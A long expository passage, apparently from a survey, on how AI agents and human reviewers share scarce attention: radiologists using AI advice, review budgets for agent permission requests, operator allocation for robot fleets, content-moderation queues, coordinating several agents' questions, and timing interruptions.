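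AI advice can work surprisingly badly in other settings. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the patient's history did. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

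Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image. In the model that fitted best, with "log-odds" meaning log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

log-odds after advice = 0.26 × (AI's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate) + 0.88 × own log-odds.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist and the AI each notice the same faint shadow and put the chance at 30%. If the AI has noticed nothing else, its prediction adds no information, and the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. Under the formula, the radiologist instead moves to 40%, because a prediction above the 10% base rate counts as new evidence. The radiologists' choices implied that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding, which means treating patients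 when the probability is above one third. The redundant prediction would therefore change the decision from not treating to treating.

Advice becomes harmful only because of the double counting. A radiologist who just gave the advice too little weight would still move in the right direction, but would gain less from it than they could have.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best policy, given how these radiologists behaved. It gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Where the AI was confident, it did better than the radiologists it advised, and where it was unsure, unaided radiologists did better. The policy extends the formal deferral rule's comparison between AI and person by adding a third option, a person with advice. For one lung condition, it involved radiologists in 51% of cases when a missed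 diagnosis was considered serious enough, mostly without advice. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI's advice.

The policy is a calculation that nobody has tried on patients. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an older image classifier, and the radiologists got no feedback on their answers during the experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reported a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that it was best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest, and that showing those people the AI's prediction added a negligible benefit. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident.

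### How general the problem is

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, and 0.46 better than the person when the person was better alone.

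Two tasks in one of these experiments show the pattern:

| | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, adding a human check because the AI has become better than the staff could be a problem, since the staff may overrule it when it is right.

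The meta-analysis gives much less support to the other half of the argument, that dividing the work in advance succeeds. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a clear loss to a large gain.

These experiments may also be too pessimistic about advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions that gave people the right answers as they went along. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session with no feedback. With feedback, the human and AI together scored on average 0.12 above the better of the two alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 below. The gap was wider in studies where the AI explained its advice.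 None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may explain the gap, and the overall difference is uncertain.

Screening radiologists get feedback because they learn what happened to the women they recalled. MASAI's results are consistent with learning. In Lång and colleagues' interim report on the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening had found 244 cancers and double reading had found 203. The 20% difference just missed statistical significance. By the end of the trial, the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the system and come to trust it, but chance could also explain a change of that size.

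Despite the instruction for the riskiest 1%, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women. Radiologists elsewhere are also selective about accepting AI results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but 84% of its positive ones. These rates don't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right.

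PRAIM's design avoids part of the problem that Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays, where AI advice did harm when the system's confidence was low. Vara gives no advice in such cases, and its alerts appear only after the radiologist has formed a view. These two features may explain why advice worked in Germany, but no trial has yet compared the same system with and without them.

### What other fields can take from screening

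MASAI's reduction in second checks is the result that transfers most easily to other fields. A company that has two people review every contract or code change could try cutting second reviews in the same way, provided it has a score that ranks risky cases above safe ones. Designers could also copy PRAIM's order, in which the person judges first and the system then flags a disagreement only when its confidence is high.

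MASAI is weak evidence for letting a machine proceed alone, because its rule chose between one reader and two, whereas an AI agent usually chooses between asking one person and asking nobody. Eisemann and colleagues came closest to testing that choice when they calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations labelled "normal". Readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would stay 16.7% above ordinary double reading. In the AI group, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 examinations with that label. Finding those 20 took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 per cancer, compared with 7 per cancer across the whole group. Many programmes might accept that trade-off. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as well once the easy ones had gone, and people's performance in searching for rare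 targets depends on how rare the targets are.

Screening is also unusually stable. Every woman has the same standard views taken, and MASAI used one version of its AI throughout. But an AI's scores can change when it is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian data and found that the share of detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The same cut-off would therefore leave about half as many of these cancers with a single reader. AI agents work in a less stable setting, because their tasks change as well as their models.

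The organisers of a screening programme know roughly how many women will come and how many have cancer, so they can set the cut-off to fit the review time available. The readers are also specialists. Most of those in the MASAI trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year, while a person asked to approve an AI agent's command may never have seen a similar command.

Ground truth is probably the hardest part of these trials to reproduce in other fields. A biopsy settles whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry eventually records most of the cancers that screening missed, including those in women whom nobody flagged. MASAI could therefore check that fewer readings had not led to many more missed cancers. Few other fields have a comparable record of errors. A wrongly approved loan may come to light in a year or two, but a wrongly refused one usually never does, and a security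 hole in an agent's code may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Without such a record, an operator has to rely on random audits, which could use up much of the time that routing saved.

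## Sharing one person's attention among many tasks

In the earlier example, an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day made 100 requests under the threshold rule, which works only if somebody has time for all of them. Suppose the reviewer has time for only 50. The other figures stay the same: 900 actions have a 0.1% chance of harm, 90 have a 2% chance and 10 have a 20% chance. Each harm costs 200, each request costs 2, and the reviewer never errs.

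The agent should ask about all ten of the riskiest actions and 40 of the 90 in the middle. These 50 requests cost 100. The 50 unreviewed middle actions cost 4 each on average, or 200 in total, and the 900 safest actions cost 180 as before. The total is 480 a day, the lowest possible with 50 reviews, compared with 380 when reviews are unlimited.

One more review would prevent an expected harm of 4 and cost 2, so it would save a net 2. This saving is the price of attention, which economists would call a shadow price. Nobody pays it, but every request uses up a review that some other action could have had. If *λ* stands for this price, the threshold rule becomes

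ask when *pH* > *c* + *λ*,

where *λ* is just high enough to keep the number of requests within the review budget.

| Reviews available | Lowest total cost a day | Price of attention | Threshold for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 750 | 38 | 20% |
| 50 | 480 | 2 | 2% |
| 100 or more | 380 | 0 | 1% |

With 50 reviews, the middle actions are exactly at the threshold, and the agent sends the reviewer as many of them as there is time for. With five reviews, even some of the riskiest actions go ahead unchecked, so another review would save 40 − 2 = 38.

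The price is also useful for staffing decisions. A second reviewer who could answer another 50 requests would save 100 a day, so hiring one makes sense if it costs less than 100 a day on top of the 2 per request. If one team's price is 38 and another's is 2, moving one review from the second team to the first saves 36.

A fixed threshold works only while the supply of reviews and the mix of actions stay about the same. If a faulty update produced 60 of the riskiest actions in one day, the price would jump to 38, and an agent that still asked at 2% would fill the queue with questions that delay the serious ones. Some companies already adjust their thresholds. Wang and colleagues mention that when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate a case.

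### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on supervising several robots offers a quick estimate of how many machines one person can handle. The neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can keep running, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

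If a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its user's time, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the user deals with one agent, the other four keep working, and the next one needs attention just as the user becomes free.

That schedule needs perfect timing. If both durations instead vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions, the usual choice in queueing theory), each of the five agents waits about 6 minutes on average before its 5-minute interaction begins, and the user is still idle a fifth of the time. The formula also leaves out the time people need to remember what an agent was doing. If that takes two and a half minutes, the fan-out drops from five to below four.

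A high fan-out can also be a bad sign. An agent that stops asking questions has a longer neglect time, so the formula gives it a higher fan-out even if it now makes mistakes its user would have prevented. The formula should therefore use how long an agent can safely be left alone, which is harder to measure than how long it runs before its next question.

Nor does the formula identify which agent to help when two need attention at once.

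### A price for each robot's state

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies that choice for delivery robots that travel through a city by a series of waypoints. At each step, a robot may reach its next waypoint, stay where it is or develop a fault that leaves it stuck until a human operator helps. Operators can also drive a working robot, which may be worthwhile on a difficult stretch of road. Each operator can help only one robot at a time, and the aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays and assistance.

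In principle, a computer could work out the best allocation for every possible state of the fleet. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, two for each waypoint (with and without a fault) and one for the final goal. Ten such robots have about 577 billion combinations of states, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the fleet grows.

Dahiya and colleagues instead treat the fleet as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses which of several options to spend a limited resource on. In a restless bandit, unlike an ordinary one, the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them, just as a robot without an operator may drive on or get stuck.

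Peter Whittle's method for these problems splits the fleet into separate robots by putting a price on help:

1. Take one robot and imagine that an operator is always available to it for a fee *λ* per step.
2. For each state of the robot, find the fee at which helping and not helping are equally good. This is the state's Whittle index.
3. At each step, send the available operators to the robots with the highest indices, leaving out any robot whose index is not above zero.

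The fee has the same role as the price of attention in the first example. If the price rose until the number of robots worth helping equaled the number of operators, those robots would be the ones with the highest indices.

For a stuck robot, the calculation is short. Suppose it costs *w* per step until someone frees it, help frees it with probability *q* at each step, and it costs nothing afterwards. If *γ* is the discount factor, which gives later costs slightly less weight, the index is

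*γwq* / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.99, a robot that loses 4 per step and has a 20% chance of being freed has an index of about 79. One that loses 2 per step and has a 60% chance has an index of about 119. The operator should help the second robot first because, although it is less urgent, a minute of attention achieves more there.

The method needs a condition called indexability: if leaving the robot alone is best in some state at one fee, it must also be best there at every higher fee. Otherwise, helping a robot in that state might be worthwhile at fees of 3 and 7 but not at 5, and the state would have no single index. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked separately for each robot and waypoint. The conditions always hold if the operator can drive a stuck robot on to its next waypoint. If the operator can only reset the robot where it stands, they hold as long as faults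 are not too likely and resets work often enough. In one example, a success rate of about 15% per step is enough.

The index policy's cost stayed within 13% of the optimum in simulations with up to four robots and two operators, where the optimum is small enough a problem to compute exactly. With up to 25 robots, it beat every other policy Dahiya and colleagues tried. The worst policy waited for robots to get stuck and then helped some of them at random. Under every policy, the average cost per robot rose with the number of robots per operator, so ordering requests better reduces the effect of having too few operators but doesn't eliminate it.

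Adding a robot requires calculating indices only for that robot, which makes the method practical for large fleets. But the simulations assumed that all probabilities were known, the operators were identical, and no robot's progress affected another's.

### Deferral when the experts are busy

The deferral rules discussed earlier send each case to whoever is most likely to be right, which may give one expert more work than anyone could do. When experts have limited time, the best person for a case depends on which other cases need review. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one case.

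| | Analyst A right | Analyst B right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A, who is slightly better at it, and leaves case 2 to B. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.55. Swapping the analysts raises it to 1.80.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes a system that finds such swaps automatically. It collects the cases for a period, such as a day, and sets how many each expert can take. One model estimates how likely the classifier is to be right on each case, and another estimates the same for each expert. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best arrangement within fixed limits, then assigns the whole batch at once. Only the solver uses the workload limits, so the operator can change them when someone is on holiday without retraining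 any of the models.

The test used bank account applications and teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, who shared the flagged applications with a classifier in roughly equal parts. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six settings, it clearly beat a method that offered each case to the best analyst and moved to the next when that analyst was full. This advantage can't be attributed to the solver alone, because the two systems also estimated the analysts' accuracy in different ways. In the sixth setting, the system did no better than random assignment because its model of the analysts failed to predict which of their decisions were likely to be right, leaving the solver with bad estimates.

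The paper also objects to training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the classifier neglect the cases that people are supposed to handle, which is dangerous if those people may be away. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how scarce people become. In the earlier letter-sorting example, joint training produced a program that could sort Welsh letters and left the English ones to the clerk. With no clerk, that program sorts 68 letters correctly, while the separately trained program, which learned English, sorts 71. Once the clerk can read nine letters a day, the jointly trained program does better again. Separate training therefore protects against days when almost nobody is available.

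A clear drawback of assigning a batch is that cases have to wait until the batch is complete. That may be acceptable for a bank application but not for a threatening post that thousands of people are reading.

### Queues that also supply the training data

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, dealt with posts that arrive continuously. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. A platform of this kind makes three decisions that are easy to run together:

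- **Classification:** whether a new post stays up or comes down for now.
- **Admission:** whether the post joins the queue for human review.
- **Scheduling:** which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. They remove posts above the higher threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send those in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviews, because the average harm of a type of post does not show how much harm varies among posts of that type.

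Suppose that every post of one type does a harm of 0.1 per hour. A rule based on averages sends these posts to reviewers because their average harm is close to zero, but the reviewers would give the same answer every time. Suppose also that four in five posts of another type do a harm of 2 per hour, and the fifth is worth 3 per hour to its readers. The average harm is 1, so the platform removes them all and loses 0.6 per post per hour by removing the good ones. Reviewing the second type is far more useful, although its average is further from zero.

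Their policy, called BACID, calculates this avoidable loss over the time people would see the post. It admits the post for review if the loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Reviewers then work on the type with the most waiting posts, adjusted for how long that type takes to review. The loss required for admission therefore rises and falls with the queue, so nobody has to forecast how scarce attention will be. On a quiet night, the policy admits posts that it would have left to the machine on a busy afternoon.

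The policy so far assumes that the platform knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, the platform has to learn this from the reviewers' answers, and it gets answers only about posts it admitted to the queue. The answers also arrive late because each post has to wait for review. Researchers who study learning with delayed feedback usually treat the delay as external, but here the policy causes it. If the platform admits many posts to learn faster, the queue gets longer and every answer takes longer to arrive. Changing the order of the queue changes which answers come late.

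A standard approach to learning is to judge uncertain options by their most favourable estimate, which here means admitting a post for review if that estimate makes the review worthwhile. Lykouris and Weng prove that this can be inefficient, because it counts a review's benefit for the post itself but not the information it gives about later posts. Their learning policy adds a separate queue for posts that are useful mainly for learning. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it never holds more than one, so learning can't use up all their time.

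The proofs concern average regret, which is how much worse a policy does per period than a benchmark that knows the harm of every type and has the same limited reviewers. Let *K* be the number of types and *ℓ* the longest time for which a post stays in view. Leaving out constants,

- relying only on the machine or only on reviewers can cost at least *ℓ*,
- BACID costs at most √(*Kℓ*), and no deterministic policy can guarantee an order of growth below √*ℓ*,
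- learning adds at most about *Kℓ*/√*T* after *T* periods, which shrinks towards zero.

If posts stay in view 100 times as long, BACID's bound grows only tenfold. A real platform may describe posts in so many ways that *K* is very large, so another version of the policy groups types that take similar time to review and learns from the features they share.

These results hold even when the number of posts and reviewers changes over time. They describe how losses grow, not how large they would be on a particular platform, and they assume that a reviewer always sees the true harm of a post. If reviewers made mistakes, the platform would train its classifier on those mistakes too.

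### Agents that can search, ask or work

Unlike a post waiting for a reviewer, an AI agent can keep working while it waits for a person. It may find the missing fact itself, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. Wang and colleagues' model, discussed earlier for a single agent, also covers several agents that share one person.

Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can make one search, do one unit of independent work or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the person answers it or the agent withdraws it after a successful search. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. A central controller decides which agents search, which work, which questions go to the person, and which the person answers first.

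Failed searches make further searches less promising because they are evidence that the fact isn't in the records at all. If the fact is there with probability *p*, and each search then finds it with probability *α*, the chance of success after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is away if

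*q*(*k*) · (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*<sub>s</sub>,

where *c*<sub>s</sub> is the cost of a search, *η* the cost of an answer and *w* the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the person an answer and saves the agent an average wait of 1/*a* periods. In the earlier example, where *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the person is available half the time and a success is worth 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. A search costs 0.1, so the agent should give up after its fifth failure, when the chance of success has fallen to about 2%.

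A numerical example helps explain the earlier finding that other work can make an agent ask sooner. Suppose the fact has an even chance of being in the records, and one search settles whether it is there. The person is again available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 each for a notification, an answer and a period of delay.

| | Expected cost if the agent searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
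|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching takes no working time from an agent that has nothing else to do, and if the search succeeds, the agent doesn't need to notify anyone. When the agent still has work to do, the lost working time makes searching first slightly worse than asking.

The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the software made agents stop searching once they had asked, the agent in the second row would search first, at a cost of 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%.

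### Why agents can't be ranked one by one

The Whittle index gives each robot a score that doesn't depend on the other robots. No score of this kind is always right for agents that can search for themselves. Wang and colleagues' counterexample uses three tasks. The person is always available, one search settles whether a fact is in the records, and the penalty for each search or question is very small.

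| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the fact is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If A and B are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.135 for B first. If C is added, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65. Because A and B are the same in both cases, a score based on each task alone would rank them the same way both times, so it can't give the best order in both cases.

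With only two tasks, making B wait does little harm, so the person answers A, the urgent one, first. C adds a question that only the person can answer. If the person starts with A, B and C will probably both need answers later. If the person starts with B while A searches, A has a 75% chance of finding its own fact, which would leave the person free for C.

Wang and colleagues' method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, looks at tasks two at a time. Let *V<sub>i</sub>* be the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it had a person to itself, and *V<sub>ij</sub>* the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they share one. The difference,

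Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> = *V<sub>ij</sub>* − *V<sub>i</sub>* − *V<sub>j</sub>*,

is the price of sharing. A computer can solve problems with one or two tasks exactly. The policy estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up every *V<sub>i</sub>* and every Δ<sub>*ij*</sub>. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

Suppose three agents have no work left and can't find their facts by searching. They lose 4, 2 and 1 units of value per period of delay. The person is available half the time, so each answer delays the others by two periods on average. In each pair, the task that loses less per period waits. The pairwise loss is therefore 2 × 2 = 4 for the first two tasks and 1 × 2 = 2 for each pair that includes the third, for a total of 8. The actual loss from sharing is also 8, because the second task waits an extra two periods (2 ×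 2 = 4) and the third an extra four (1 × 4 = 4).

The estimate can fail when three tasks create a bottleneck that no two of them would. Suppose the person is always available, and three agents each have two periods of work left before they need an answer. Any two of them can get their answers in time, but all three can't. The estimated loss from waiting is therefore zero for every pair, and a policy that relied on these estimates might put off the questions until it was too late. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues break ties in favour of answering a question now.

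The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing, and within a factor of two of optimal when no search can succeed. In the general case, where three or more agents can still usefully search, a test can certify how close the policy is to optimal on a particular set of tasks, but running it takes about as long as finding the optimum. It is still unknown whether a fixed bound holds for all such cases.

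### What coordination saves

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. These are its average savings compared with other rules:

| Rule | Saving |
|---|---|
| Never search; ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Never search; ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |
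| Weigh searching, asking and working for each task, but ignore the queue | 1.1% |

The last row shows that with three or four tasks, nearly all the benefit comes from deciding sensibly for each agent, and very little from coordinating them. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In a separate set of simulations, its advantage over the rule that ignores the queue rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A decision about 48 tasks took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer, so speed isn't an obstacle at that size.

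The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely searches are to succeed. When the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy's worst result was 10.3% above the optimum, and the rule that ignored the queue did better on average. An operator with poor estimates and few agents may prefer the simpler rule.

Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with language models in place of simulated agents. They used four agents, each running on GPT-6.1 Sol through OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by a deadline it did not know. It could extract prices and calculate costs before learning the deadline. A search gave it six documents, which might contain the deadline among old drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person and always answered correctly. The researchers ran ten sets of tasks in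 each of four settings.

When the person was always available and the search cost was high, agents asked every question under both the Pairwise Coordination Policy and the rule that ignored the queue, and the total cost was the same. The difference was largest when the person was available a quarter of the time and the search cost was 1.5. Each search had a 24% chance of success and would save an agent at most about 1.1 on average, less than the search cost, so agents that considered only their own task never searched. Under the policy, agents made 3.6 searches per set, because a success would also free the person for the other agents. This reduced the total cost by 11.2% on average. Ten sets are too few to estimate the saving precisely, because it varied widely with when the person was available, but the model's prediction was similar, at 9.4%.

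The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. The documents made the right answer clear, so the study tested coordination but not what happens when an agent wrongly believes it has found the answer. The model also doesn't let an agent proceed on a guess and redo the work later, which is often what a coding agent should do. And it treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas people tend to sit down, answer several questions in a row and leave. An agent would therefore benefit from having its question ready before the session starts.

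### How people supervise several agents today

Most people don't yet run enough agents for these methods to matter much. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many Codex agents each user ran at once during one week of June 2026, counting any overlap of at least 30 seconds.

| | Never ran two at once |
|---|---|
| Individual users | 63.9% |
| Users in organisations | 67.4% |
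| OpenAI's own staff | 10.7% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. Outside the company, most people who ran agents simultaneously never had more than two going at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found a similar pattern for Claude Code, where 84% of users ran one or two agents at a time. Both sets of figures may understate the demands on people who use several companies' tools at once.

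For someone with two agents, the order in which they ask questions matters little, and an agent that searches at the right times will help more than a clever queue. OpenAI's staff are unusual, because they know the models well and have no usage limits, but they may show where other users are heading. On an average day, the heaviest 1% of them each had agents running for a total of about 71 hours or more, equivalent to around three agents running around the clock.

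Anthropic has similar data on its own employees, from a study that Nathan Wilmers and colleagues published in October 2026. By August, agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

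TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports the study's finding that Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. In an hour-long session, that leaves 12 minutes of work, so doubling the agent's speed would save only 6 minutes. The figure does not prove that people have too many agents, because an agent that works for two minutes and then waits eight for a user who is at lunch also spends 80% of its time waiting, even if no other agents are competing for the user's attention. It may also make sense to let a cheap agent wait if that means an expensive person never has to.

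The employees' own accounts are more direct evidence of a shortage of attention. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Wang and colleagues note that some of Anthropic's staff have built their own tools to sort their agents' requests. Outside Anthropic, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a growing number of heavy users who feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents at once. The models in this section limit how many questions a person can answer in a period, but none includes a decline in the quality of answers as the person tires.

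## Choosing the moment to interrupt

A person who gets a request has to read and answer it, then find their way back to what they were doing. In models of shared attention, the effort of getting back is usually fixed. Wang and colleagues, for example, assign the same penalty to a notification whatever the person is doing when it arrives. In practice that effort depends heavily on the moment, so a system that has rightly decided to ask can still spare the person a lot of it by choosing when.

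### What an interruption costs

The worst losses can come after the person has dealt with the interruption. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were going through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a windshear warning. The crew handled the call but never went back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

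Even very short interruptions can make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a task with a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step, doubled the rate of sequence errors immediately afterwards, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other errors did not increase, so people still did each step properly but were more likely to do the wrong one. A permission prompt that takes only three seconds to approve may therefore still cause mistakes in the work it interrupts.

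Estimates of the time people need to resume work range from seconds to many minutes, mostly because researchers measure different things. In laboratory experiments, researchers usually measure the time until the first useful keystroke, and participants have nothing else to do. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 27 Microsoft employees at their normal work for two weeks. After an email alert, people took nine and a half minutes on average to go back to any of the windows they had left, and after an instant message they took eight. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to resume the task itself. People took longer to return to windows that were mostly covered by others than to windows that were still visible, which suggests that some people had forgotten the covered ones.

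People presumably spent some of those minutes on work email, since they opened emails at about seven times their usual rate while away from their main task. The study had no comparison period without alerts, but it does show that an alert often starts a chain of other activities, which a laboratory experiment would miss.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), however, found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seem to have compensated by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. An employer who measured only output would miss these effects. The type of work probably matters too, since McFarlane cites research in which interruptions improved performance in some settings but reduced it on complex tasks.

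### Four ways to coordinate interruptions

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of interrupting people. An immediate interruption breaks into the person's work at once. In a negotiated interruption, the system signals that something is waiting, and the person decides when to deal with it. A mediated interruption goes through a program that estimates when the person can be disturbed. A scheduled interruption arrives at a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes.

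To compare the four methods, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers back and forth to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times, in three different places. A second task, matching coloured shapes, kept interrupting the player and completely covered the game while it kept running. Every player tried all four methods, in trials of four and a half minutes with 59 jumpers and 80 matches.

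In the negotiated version, a blank matching task flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player chose when to switch to the matches. In the mediated version, the computer held matches back while many jumpers were on the screen. In the scheduled version, the computer switched to the waiting matches every 25 seconds.

| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Saving jumpers | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Matching correctly | Any except immediate | Immediate |
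| Matching promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Completing all the matches | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Switching tasks as little as possible | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the player | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small differences in promptness are critical, in which case immediate interruption is best. But with negotiation, some requests wait a long time or never get an answer. Seventeen players liked negotiation best, but five ranked it last.

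Scheduled interruptions did poorly partly because players could not pause the game. A switch every 25 seconds often came when several jumpers were in the air. An interruption is less disruptive to someone editing a report, because the report stays as it was. The mediated method may also have done worse because it measured workload crudely, by counting the jumpers on the screen.

A chat window that blocks everything until the user clicks "allow" is an immediate interruption. A badge showing that an agent has a question is a negotiated one, which is the better default for most questions as long as the agent has something useful to do while it waits.

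### Waiting for a breakpoint

A mediator needs a way to recognise a good moment to interrupt. Psychologists have found that people who watch someone do a task largely agree on where one unit of action ends and the next begins. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, call these boundaries breakpoints and distinguish three sizes. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it might be a fine breakpoint, switching to another file in the same project a medium one, and switching from programming to a music player a coarse one.

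*Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005), an earlier experiment, tested how much the exact moment matters. Twelve people planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. The researchers used pupil-size data from previous work to find the boundaries within each task where mental workload was lowest and highest. In route planning, the best moment to interrupt was after the user completed the second route and before they chose between the two. The worst was when the user had a figure in mind but had not yet typed it in. At the chosen moment, the experimenter sent a news article to the user's screen, and the user had to read it and pick a title.

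| Moment of the interruption | Time to resume the task |
|---|---|
| Lowest workload | 2.1 seconds |
| Random | 5.7 seconds |
| Highest workload | 6.7 seconds |

The best and worst moments were typically only a few seconds apart, so a short delay could cut the time people took to resume their task by about two thirds. That saves only four or five seconds, though, and with 12 people the difference in annoyance was not statistically reliable. The argument for timing interruptions carefully depends on how many occur in a working year and on the chance that a badly timed one causes an error or a long diversion.

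Oasis automates this. A program with a notification to deliver specifies a breakpoint size, and Oasis monitors the user's activity and signals the program when it detects a breakpoint of that size. Interruptions at coarser breakpoints are less disruptive, but those breakpoints are rarer, so the notification is delayed longer. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that its statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes apart. Notifications at breakpoints still reduced users' frustration.

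AI agents tend to ask questions at their own breakpoints, such as when they finish a subtask. These may not coincide with the user's breakpoints, and an agent with access only to its own terminal can't detect that its user is halfway through a sentence in another window.

### Bounded deferral

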